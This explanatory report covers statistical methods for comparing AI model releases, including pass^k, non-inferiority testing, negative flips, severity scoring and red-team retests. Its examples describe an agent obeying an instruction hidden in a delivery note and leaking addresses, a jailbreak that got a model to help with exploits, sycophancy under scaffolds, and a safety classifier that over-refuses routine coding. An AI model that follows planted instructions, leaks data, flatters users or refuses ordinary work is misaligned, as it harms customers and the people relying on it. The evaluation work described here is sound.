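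Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, this method often gives more precise estimates but relies on more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about penguins and a set of logic problems, but their answers to any one penguin question were more consistent, and their performance varied more from one penguin question to another. A team investigating a performance regression would look for particular bad items in the penguin set and for general instability in the logic set.

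### When the harm is rare

Suppose the repaired agent leaks no address in 300 independent runs. The standard-error formula then gives zero, as if the team knew the leak rate exactly. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a set of runs that all succeed or all fail doesn't establish a true success rate of 100% or zero.

A better approach is to ask how high the leak rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of a clean result. With a leak rate p, the chance of no leaks in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

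p ≈ 3/n.

If a test finds no leaks in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, which would allow up to about 1,000 leaks in 100,000 similar conversations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs had leaked, the limit would be about 1.6%.

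A clean result is also weak evidence that the repair worked unless the baseline leaked often enough. If the baseline leaked in 0.5% of runs, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no leaks in 300 runs even without the repair. The team should therefore test the repair on items that made the baseline leak frequently, and use a separate, larger test to estimate how often leaks happen in ordinary conversations.

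The rule works only if the runs are independent. If the team runs 30 requests ten times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the request, the team has closer to 30 observations than 300. The upper limit is then nearly 10%.

### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure of repeated success called pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

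pass^k = p^k.

An agent with a 95% success rate has about a 66% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A new version at 97% has a 78% chance, so a two-point improvement per run becomes a 12-point improvement over eight runs.

To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, testers calculate C(c,k) / C(n,k), the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. Nine successes in ten runs give a pass^8 of 0.20. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give 0.43, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates reliability on average. Ten runs are few, since one more success would have raised the estimate from 0.20 to 1. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the formula is valid only if earlier runs leave the environment unchanged for later ones, which is another reason to reset orders and files between runs.

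Testers should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. An average success rate of 95% could mean that every task succeeds 95% of the time, which gives a pass^8 of 66%. It could also mean that 95% of tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, which gives a pass^8 of 95%. In the second case, the shop could route the failing tasks to staff, but in the first it couldn't predict which conversations would fail.

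In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, a gap of about nine points. The gap grew to about 30 points when they counted only tasks that a model completed all 20 times, which were 47.5% of the tasks for Opus 5 and 17.6% for Kimi-K3. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so most of its successes must come from tasks that it does very consistently.

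### Has reliability improved across releases?

Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose considerably, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on customer-service tasks from *τ-bench* and barely visible on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. They remained inconsistent from run to run, and on GAIA they became no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

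The study's small size limits how much we can conclude from the trend. Removing 24 tasks with errors left the customer-service test with only 26 tasks, each run five times, so a real improvement of a few points would be hard to detect. The study also used one harness per benchmark, and other harnesses might give different results. Li and colleagues' results, which come from newer models and many more runs, support the broader point, since even their leading model failed at least once on more than half of the tasks.

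Milletarì and Kundu used the same 507 tasks to compare Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

| Scenario | Success before | Success after | Tasks better | Tasks worse | Statistically clear changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 62 | 24 | 35 |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 58 | 28 | 32 |
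| Consulting | 45.7% | 54.5% | 57 | 30 | 41 |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 45 | 16 | 10 |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 69 | 28 | 46 |

The average rose in every scenario, but the observed success rate fell on 126 tasks. The last column counts changes in either direction whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Only 164 of the 417 tasks whose observed rate changed meet that criterion, so 20 runs were often too few to tell whether a task had really got better or worse.

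The new version's advantage disappeared when Milletarì and Kundu counted a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. This suggests that training mainly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do. The average gains are well beyond run-to-run noise. However, their standard errors, around one point, match what that noise alone would produce, so the standard errors seem to apply only to these 507 tasks and to understate the uncertainty about the gains on similar tasks.

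### "No significant regression" and "no worse"

"No significant regression" in a release note may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. Suppose the shop checks for over-refusal with 200 ordinary questions. The baseline wrongly refuses 10. The new version answers 6 of those but refuses 10 others, for a total of 14. McNemar's test gives p = 0.45, so the two-point increase isn't significant. But its 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 1.9 points to an increase of 5.9, so the new version could be refusing almost six more customers in every hundred.

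To show that the new version is no worse, the team needs a non-inferiority test. The team decides in advance how much worse a result it could accept, and releases the version only if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. With a margin of three points, the over-refusal check fails because the interval extends to 5.9. In the 1,000-item example, the interval for the change in failures runs from a decrease of 2.2 points to a decrease of 0.2, so the new version would pass with any margin.

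*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a related method, the equivalence test, which sets limits in both directions before the comparison. This test suits a change that should have no effect, such as moving the same model to cheaper hardware. After a safety repair, the team normally cares only whether the model got worse.

Non-inferiority testing requires the team to show that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one, so a small test now tends to delay a release that it would previously have let through. Showing this can take many items. If two versions are equally good and their results differ on 2.8% of items, the team needs about 2,200 items for an 80% chance of showing that the failure rate has risen by less than one percentage point.

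People have to choose the margin, the largest loss they will accept, because statistics can't supply it. A shop might accept two more badly formatted replies in a hundred, but not two more that leak an address. If the margin is one point, ten successive releases could each lose almost a point and still pass, leaving the system nearly ten points worse. Comparing each release with a fixed older version as well would reveal the decline.

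### Testing fifty measures at once

Suppose the team tracks 50 measures, such as leaks, refusals and refund errors in several languages, and tests each at the 5% level. Even if nothing has changed, it should expect 2.5 significant differences. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

About half of these false alarms will look like improvements and the rest like regressions. A team that searches 50 results for improvements will therefore usually find some, and a critic will usually find regressions in the same results.

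The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 measures, each must reach p < 0.001, and the chance of any false alarm falls to 5% or less. But real regressions also become harder to detect. A test that would have caught a regression 80% of the time at the 5% level will now catch it only about 31% of the time. Restoring the 80% takes a little over twice as much data, which agrees with the increase from nine to 20 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated for a two-point difference. The improvement in the 1,000-item example, with p = 0.036, would no longer be significant if it were one of 50 measures.

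A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It misses fewer real changes, but some of the regressions it flags will be false alarms.

For safety measures, a missed regression usually does more harm than an unnecessary investigation, so a strict correction at the start can be a poor choice. The team can instead flag every difference that is significant at the 5% level, then repeat the flagged tests with new runs and, where possible, new items. A false alarm has a 2.5% chance of reaching significance again in the same direction, so about 0.06 of the original 2.5 false alarms would remain on average. The team should name its few most important measures before testing and give each its own margin, so that adding dozens of minor measures doesn't make a leak harder to detect.

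## How can a version with a better average fail on cases the old one passed?

When the shop's failures fell from 40 to 28 in 1,000 items, eight of the 28 were on items that the baseline had passed. Each of these is a negative flip, and their share of all items is the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = (items the baseline passed and the new version fails) / (all items) = 8 / 1,000 = 0.8%.

The 20 repaired items are positive flips, a rate of 2.0%. The average shows only the difference between the positive and negative flip rates, here 1.2 points, so it can rise even when an update breaks many items, as long as the update repairs slightly more.

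*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced this measure for image-recognition models. One early remedy was distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extended the idea to attacks, since a new version can fail on tampered inputs that the old one handled correctly.

### Why users notice the flips

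People learn what a system does well and arrange their work around it. In *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue that negative flips upset this understanding and can leave users dissatisfied with a model that is better on average. Suppose the shop's staff know that the agent handles parcel questions well but often gets exchanges wrong, so they check every exchange and no parcel questions. If the new version repairs some exchanges, the staff still have to check them until they learn to trust it. If it fails on a parcel question, the mistake reaches the customer unchecked. Eight new failures like this could easily cost the shop more than it saves from 20 repairs.

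An update can cause trouble even when it only replaces one wrong answer with another. If the old agent always wrote "store credit" where it should have written "refund", a clerk could correct it by habit, but that habit no longer works once the new version writes "exchange" instead. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore propose a second rate that also counts items that both versions get wrong in different ways.

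They measured flips in four updates of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. For each task, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on both the old and the new model. The table gives their results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. The last column is the old model's accuracy multiplied by the new model's error rate, which is the expected flip rate if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

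| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | Expected if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% | 71.5% | 10.5% | 20.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 15.3% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 9.8% |

In the Llama update, about one answer in ten became wrong and a similar number became right, so accuracy rose by less than 0.2 points. A team that looked only at the average would have missed these changes. Updates with small gains had the most flips.

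To reduce flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained another adapter on the new model. Training pulls this adapter towards the new model's predictions where it predicts the next token correctly, and towards the old model's where it doesn't. In the Llama update, this cut the flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Fewer errors leave less room for flips, so some of the reduction probably comes from the higher accuracy rather than closer agreement with the old model. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, the flip rate rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. The method could also carry the old model's biases into the new one, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues mention but did not study.

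### Can a team predict which answers will flip?

Training an adapter requires access to the weights. An easier approach would be to spot the requests that the new version is likely to handle worse than the old one, and send those to a person or the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signals that a team could compute while the models answer. They studied five updates, each within one model family: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. All the models are small (seven to nine billion parameters) and have open weights. Each version answered every item once, at temperature zero.

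Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark, but all 30 had negative flips. Sheng and Lu divide the number of flips by the number of items the old model got right, not by all items. This barely changes the rate for the shop (8/960 is also 0.8%), but it changes the rate a lot when the old model was weak.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points | Old correct answers lost | Most useful signal |
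|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% | New model's confidence |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% | New model's confidence |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% | Usually the new model's confidence |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% | Comparison of both models' probabilities |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% | Comparison of both models' probabilities |
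| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% | Comparison of both models' probabilities |

The 55.2% is for Mistral on MATH, where the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved, yet accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Those 248 flips are only about 5% of the 5,000 problems in the set, so anyone quoting a flip rate should give the denominator. On GPQA, accuracy was close to the 25% that guessing would achieve, so many of the flips are probably lucky guesses that the new version didn't repeat.

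Sheng and Lu used the new model's confidence as their starting point. For a multiple-choice question, confidence is the probability that the model gives its chosen option. For a longer answer, it is the average log-probability of the tokens. They then tested whether each other signal improved the prediction. Some signals describe a single model, such as the gap between its two favourite options or how widely it spreads its attention over the text. Others compare the two versions. Likelihood drift, for example, takes the text that the new model wrote and measures how much more probable the new model finds it than the old one does:

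likelihood drift = average over tokens of (log p_new − log p_old).

A related signal, token divergence, compares the two models' probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Representation drift compares their internal states.

Sheng and Lu scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip above a random item that stayed correct, so guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the other single-model signals seldom added anything. Comparing the two models' probabilities for the answer options raised the score, but they set that comparison aside because it nearly restates the result. If the old model was right and the new one chooses a different option, the item has flipped.

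Confidence was less useful for harder mathematics and for code. Likelihood drift and token divergence gave clear gains on MATH in three of the five updates, and the most frequent gains on the two programming benchmarks. In the Gemma update, confidence scored 0.42 on HumanEval, worse than guessing, and likelihood drift raised the score by 0.22. But the signals were inconsistent even within one benchmark. On MATH, token divergence added 0.086 for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 but nothing for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, where representation drift did better. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

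Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the kind of output explains the pattern. A multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, and the model's confidence applies to that decision. A mistake on any line can make a program fail, and a model can write a faulty line fluently and with high confidence. This hypothesis doesn't explain why the best signal also changes from one update to the next.

The old model's low confidence on an item predicted a flip fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores from 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on HumanEval, where scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. A team that retests only the items on which the old model had low confidence will therefore miss many regressions. Sheng and Lu treated a sixth update, Llama 2 to 3, as a boundary case because the new model scored 29 points higher on average. In that update, flips on MMLU-Pro were more common where the old model had been confident,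 with a score of 0.30. The two Llama models also divide text into different tokens, which makes token-by-token comparisons unreliable.

These scores depend on the team knowing which answers the old model got right, which it doesn't in ordinary use. Without that information, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The score for likelihood drift sometimes fell less. On HumanEval, it went from 0.80 to 0.76 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5.

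Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three trials, Gemma on HumanEval, this repaired five negative flips (29.4%) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a net gain of about three tasks. In the other two trials, the comparison signals flagged about 27% and 31% of the flips, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points or stayed the same because the old model also failed some requests that the new one had answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

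The study is good evidence that flips are common in small open models, but weaker evidence about which signal to use. Some of the programming results depend on as few as ten flips, and because each item was run only once, some flips may be due to chance. The shop couldn't use most of these signals anyway, because they require internal data that closed models don't provide.

### Regressions by kind of fault

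A flip shows only that an item's pass or fail result changed, but a program that passes its tests may still be slow or badly written. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares two models on several qualities of the Python code they write. Each model attempts every task ten times. The tool runs the code against tests, scans it for faults such as missing imports (lines that load a library the program needs), and compares the speed and memory use of correct programs.

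The switch from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o shows why the separate measures are useful. A team that tested only correctness on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short algorithmic tasks, would have approved the update because the share of correct programs rose by 4.2 percentage points. But the share with a missing import or declaration also rose, by 10.7 points. On BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks are closer to everyday software work, the share with that fault rose by 51.6 points and the share of correct programs fell by 12.2 points.

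GPT-4o-mini improved on GPT-4o's correctness on both benchmarks, by 3.5 and 11.4 points, but its code ran significantly slower on 80.5% of the HumanEval+ tasks. The paper's abstract calls this "up to 80% performance degradation", but the figure is the share of tasks on which the code was slower and doesn't measure how much slower it was.

Further training can have similar side effects. A version of CodeLlama trained on exercises in Kotlin, another programming language, wrote slightly more correct Python programs on HumanEval+, but the share of its programs with syntax errors rose by 12.9 percentage points. Abbassi and colleagues suggest that Kotlin's syntax interfered with the Python syntax the model had already learned.

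All these models are now old. The tool also compares fault rates across a whole benchmark, not item by item. If a new version fixed a missing import in 50 programs but left out a needed one in 50 others, the tool would report no change.

### Requests that lead to a different outcome

An agent can also start to act differently on requests for which the team has no answer key. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic for two successive versions, t and t+1:

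D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)].

Here x is a request drawn at random, and g_t(x) is the outcome version t produces, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or authorising an action. In practice, D is the share of test requests on which the two versions' outcomes differ. If the shop tries 500 requests, and the new version passes 15 to staff that the old one answered and grants five refunds that the old one declined, D is 20/500, or 4%.

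Abbas and colleagues intend D for finding requests that someone should inspect. It doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad, and it gives an unauthorised refund the same weight as an unnecessary referral to staff. It also misses changes in what the agent says. If the new version still answers every question about returns but now tells customers they have 14 days instead of 30, D is zero. The team therefore needs to score correctness as well.

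Random variation also raises D, so the shop should compare it with D between two runs of the baseline, as Chen and colleagues did with their survey answers. Abbas and colleagues present a framework but no experiments, so there is no evidence yet on how many regressions D would catch.

### Gains and losses that cancel

An average can also hide a loss in one group of results behind a gain in another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first sending the questions directly and then through three kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using 500 multiple-choice questions in which the user presses for a particular answer. The score is the share of responses that don't choose that answer.

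The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has separate model calls work on each, and combines the results. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the study, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%, so the average of the two rose by one point. Across models, the score was 33.8% for direct questions and 34.5% for all four set-ups together. These averages would suggest that the choice of scaffold hardly matters, but a company that uses Opus gets no benefit from Llama's improvement.

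It is less certain that Opus became more sycophantic. Map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras found option labels in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five inputs at any position among the later calls, so the scaffold changed the test as well as the agent. In a separate experiment, five models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy with open-ended questions than with multiple-choice versions of the same items, although the two formats also had different graders. Both models ended up near 30% under map-reduce, perhaps because the missing options weakened whatever made their answers differ.

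The opposite changes are large and come from the same 500 questions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the scaffolds were simple versions built for the study, and Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The results are a good reason to test each combination of model and scaffold separately, but they don't reliably predict how sycophantic a commercial agent will be.

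### When the mix of items changes

In the same study, an average changed because the set of models changed. The average sycophancy score for direct questions was 29.2% in the post and 33.8% in the October 2026 version of the paper. Gringras had removed Gemini's answers because they came from the wrong Gemini model. Gemini had the lowest score, 6.0%, so removing it raised the average by 4.6 points without any improvement in the remaining models.

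In the extreme case, known as Simpson's paradox, every group gets worse while the overall rate improves. Suppose the shop compares 1,000 conversations from the month before an update with 1,000 from the month after, and counts how many the agent handled correctly.

| Customers writing in | Baseline | New version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 570 of 600 (95%) | 846 of 900 (94%) | −1.0 |
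| Spanish | 320 of 400 (80%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | −5.0 |
| Both | 890 of 1,000 (89.0%) | 921 of 1,000 (92.1%) | +3.1 |

The agent got worse in both languages. The overall rate rose because the second month had fewer Spanish conversations, which the agent handles less well. To remove this effect, the team can apply the new success rates to the old mix of customers:

0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 75% = 86.4%.

With the same mix of customers as before, the overall rate would have fallen by 2.6 points. The change in mix added 5.7 points, which gives the observed rise of 3.1. The shop may even have caused that change, for instance if Spanish-speaking customers gave up on the agent and phoned instead.

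If both versions attempt the same items and the team counts every run, the paradox can't occur, because each group has the same weight in both averages. It can occur if the team adds items between tests or discards runs that time out, since the discarded runs may come mostly from one group. Even with a fixed set of items, a gain in English can hide a loss in Spanish, so the team still has to check each group separately.

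### Choosing the groups in advance

The team should choose its groups before it sees any results, because searching through many groups afterwards produces false alarms, just as testing fifty measures does. It should define each group by something known before the run, such as the customer's language. A group such as "conversations in which the new version refused" depends on the result and will make the new version look bad however good it is.

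Abbas and colleagues recommend dividing results by how serious a failure could be and applying the limits on severe failures within each affected group, because a system can meet a limit on average while one group suffers far more failures. For the shop, this suggests separating requests that only look something up, requests that reveal personal data and requests that move money, and also dividing results by language. Because the new sentence in the system prompt concerns proof of identity, the team should also separate customers who have proved who they are from those who haven't. Earlier complaints and findings may suggest further groups.

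Dividing the items into more groups leaves fewer in each. If a tenth of the Spanish items change result between versions, the team needs about 300 Spanish items for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall. To judge Spanish refund requests separately, it would need about 300 of those too. A small team can therefore judge only a few groups separately.

Important groups may be rare among real customers, so the test set should contain a larger share of them than ordinary traffic does. To calculate an overall figure, the team can weight each group by its share of real requests, using the same weights for both versions.

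## How should counts of critical and high findings be compared?

A team can compare two versions' failure rates on a benchmark because both versions get the same items. Many safety reports instead list weaknesses that testers searched for and found. The shop might hire a red team, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission. The contract sets their hours and the scope, meaning the parts of the system they may attack. They try whatever they think might work within that scope, such as posing as a customer's husband or hiding an instruction in a delivery note. When an attack succeeds, they repeat it, write down the steps and the evidence, and grade the weakness's severity. The shop's engineers then check the report, merge entries that describe the same weakness, and sometimes dispute the grades.

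A security scan uses a program instead of testers to try a stored list of known attacks. This is closer to a benchmark, but an updated scanner may try more attacks and report weaknesses that the earlier AI version also had.

Either method produces a summary such as "4 critical, 11 high". After the repairs, the shop will want to repeat the exercise to see whether the numbers fall.

### How a finding gets its grade

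Most of the vocabulary comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate faults in ordinary software. The assessor answers fixed questions about a fault, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, how complex the attack is, and whether it needs an account or a victim's cooperation. Other questions cover how much damage the attack would do to the system and to others connected to it. The answers produce a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 or above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

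The scores rest on expert judgement. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the non-profit that manages the system, describes how the system's developers sorted 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups to rank them from least to most severe, and chose the boundaries between bands to match the previous version. The developers then fitted the groups in each band into that band's range of scores. A fault that scores 9.8 is therefore worse than one that scores 4.9, but not necessarily twice as bad. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is, and The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) repeats the official warning against using CVSS alone to assess it.

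CVSS takes little account of what an agent can do once an attacker controls it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing an extension called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, presented the draft in March. It starts from the CVSS score and closes part of the gap to 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M.

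F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as acting without human approval, using powerful tools and keeping long-term memory. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until its answers become inaccurate. CVSS scores this at 2.1, which is low. With F at 6.5 and T at 0.97, the extra term is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98, which raises the total to 7.1, a high score. In such cases OWASP advises the owner to restrict the agent's memory and autonomy, because patching the original fault alone would barely reduce the risk. The multipliers are judgements too, and OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional.

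Anthropic has drafted a separate scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. The sum of these scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

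### Benchmarks that ignore severity

Red teams at least record how bad each failure is, which most safety benchmarks do not. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm. Of those, 14 base the levels on earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 use their developers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason for their levels.

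A pass rate can improve while the harm grows. If, in 1,000 conversations each, the shop's old agent gives 20 rude replies and the new one gives 10 replies that contain another customer's address, the failure rate has halved but the shop is worse off. Yu and colleagues recommend treating risk as severity times likelihood, and adjusting benchmark failure rates for how often the dangerous requests occur in real use. They calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use.

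They also recommend basing severity grades on an established framework, and point to CVSS as a parallel. That would make the grades easier to defend, but not necessarily consistent. FAU's *Consistency of CVSS* summarises a study in which CVSS users graded the same vulnerabilities twice. Between 35% and 55% chose a different severity the second time. Those vulnerabilities were in conventional software, which assessors have graded for years, so there is little reason to expect more consistent grades for AI agents.

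### Why a count measures the search as well as the system

Suppose the shop's first red-team exercise takes 200 hours and produces 4 critical and 11 high findings. After the engineers make repairs, a second exercise, limited to 50 hours, produces 1 critical and 6 high findings. The shop could truthfully announce that critical findings have fallen by 75% and high findings by 45%.

| Severity | First exercise, 200 hours | Second exercise, 50 hours | First, per 100 hours | Second, per 100 hours |
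|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 11 | 6 | 5.5 | 12 |

The testers found critical weaknesses at the same rate per hour of searching as before, and high ones more than twice as fast. That doesn't show that the repairs failed, either. There were so few critical findings that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 0.02 to 10. An exact test that allows for the difference in search hours gives a two-sided p of about 0.21 for the high findings, so chance could explain the increase.

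Hourly rates have a bias of their own. Testers find the easy weaknesses early and then slow down, so a short exercise tends to have a higher rate than a long one on the same system. If a tester needs dᵢ hours on average to find weakness i, and discoveries come at random, then

expected findings after t hours = sum over all weaknesses of (1 − e^(−t/dᵢ)).

If a system has 12 high-severity weaknesses and each takes 80 hours to find on average, the formula gives 11.0 findings after 200 hours and 5.6 after 50. The shop would therefore have seen about the same counts, 11 and 6, if it had repaired nothing and stopped looking sooner.

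The shop can fix this by logging when each finding occurred, then comparing the second exercise with the first 50 hours of the original one. Hours are still a rough measure of effort, since four experts with automated tools test more in an hour than one novice typing by hand. For automated attacks, the number of attempts is a better measure.

### Equal effort and small numbers

Now let both exercises last 200 hours, with equally skilled testers, and let the critical findings fall from 4 to 1. If the two versions were equally weak, each of the five findings would be as likely to turn up in one exercise as in the other. The chance that the second exercise gets at most one of the five is 6/32, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives

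p = 2 × [C(5,0) + C(5,1)] / 2⁵ = 0.375.

A fall from 4 to 1 is therefore compatible with no change. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rates runs from almost zero to 2.5, so the new version could have critical findings at more than twice the old rate. A fall from 5 to 0 would give p = 0.06, and a fall to zero is significant at the 5% level only if it starts from 6 or more. Few red-team reports on a single product contain enough critical findings for this kind of test to detect a change.

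The calculation assumes that findings are independent, but often they are not. If a single trick exposed three of the four original weaknesses, the evidence for an improvement is even weaker.

The test also treats the findings as interchangeable and doesn't use the red team's notes on how to trigger each one. The shop can use those notes to repeat the attacks.

### Following each finding

A retest record has one row for each old finding. In the example below, the shop has released two new versions since the red team's report. Each cell gives the number of successful attacks out of the total runs. The variants are rewordings that the engineers had not seen.

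| Critical finding | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Variants on version 3 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads out an address to a confident caller | 18/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/100 | Fixed |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in a delivery note | 20/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 37/100 | Partly fixed |
| Shows order history to anyone with an order number | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 96/100 | Still present |
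| Refunds the same order twice | 15/20 | 0/20 | 14/20 | 66/100 | Returned |

The record shows one complete repair out of four, but if a second red team reported only one critical finding in version 3, the shop might think it had solved three quarters of the problem. Engineers can also use the record to decide where to look next. Something in version 3 undid the refund repair, and the filter for delivery notes probably matches the wording of the reported attack too closely.

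Evaluators need to define "fixed" in advance, including a minimum number of runs in which the attack fails, because an attack that works 10% of the time has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. "Partly fixed" covers attacks that now succeed less often and those that now succeed only when reworded.

The team should list new findings separately and try each one on version 1. If the attack works there too, the weakness is old and the testers have only now found it. If the attack works only on version 3, the changes probably introduced the weakness, and it is a regression. All six high findings in the second exercise could be old weaknesses.

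A case from June 2026 shows why the variants matter. Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that the few replies that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The block rate is good evidence about the reported technique, but Anthropic gives no figure for variants. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so a retest record for this repair would need a row for over-refusal.

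### Duplicates, new grades and stronger attackers

Several other changes can alter a count when the system has stayed the same, including a change in the rule for duplicates. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention research that combined simple public techniques and found "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, so a tester who counts combinations could report 45 findings where another reports one weakness. Grouping findings by the repair they need is usually the most practical rule, as long as the team applies it to both exercises.

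Grades can also change when the scale does. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, version 2 of CVSS had no critical band and graded everything from 7.0 up as high. A company that moved to version 3 would have seen its first critical findings without any new fault. The choice of scale has a similar effect on OWASP's ten worked examples. OWASP publishes the examples' CVSS scores, and their AIVSS scores with weak safeguards. The last two rows apply OWASP's other safeguard multipliers to the same examples.

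| Scale | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS v4.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
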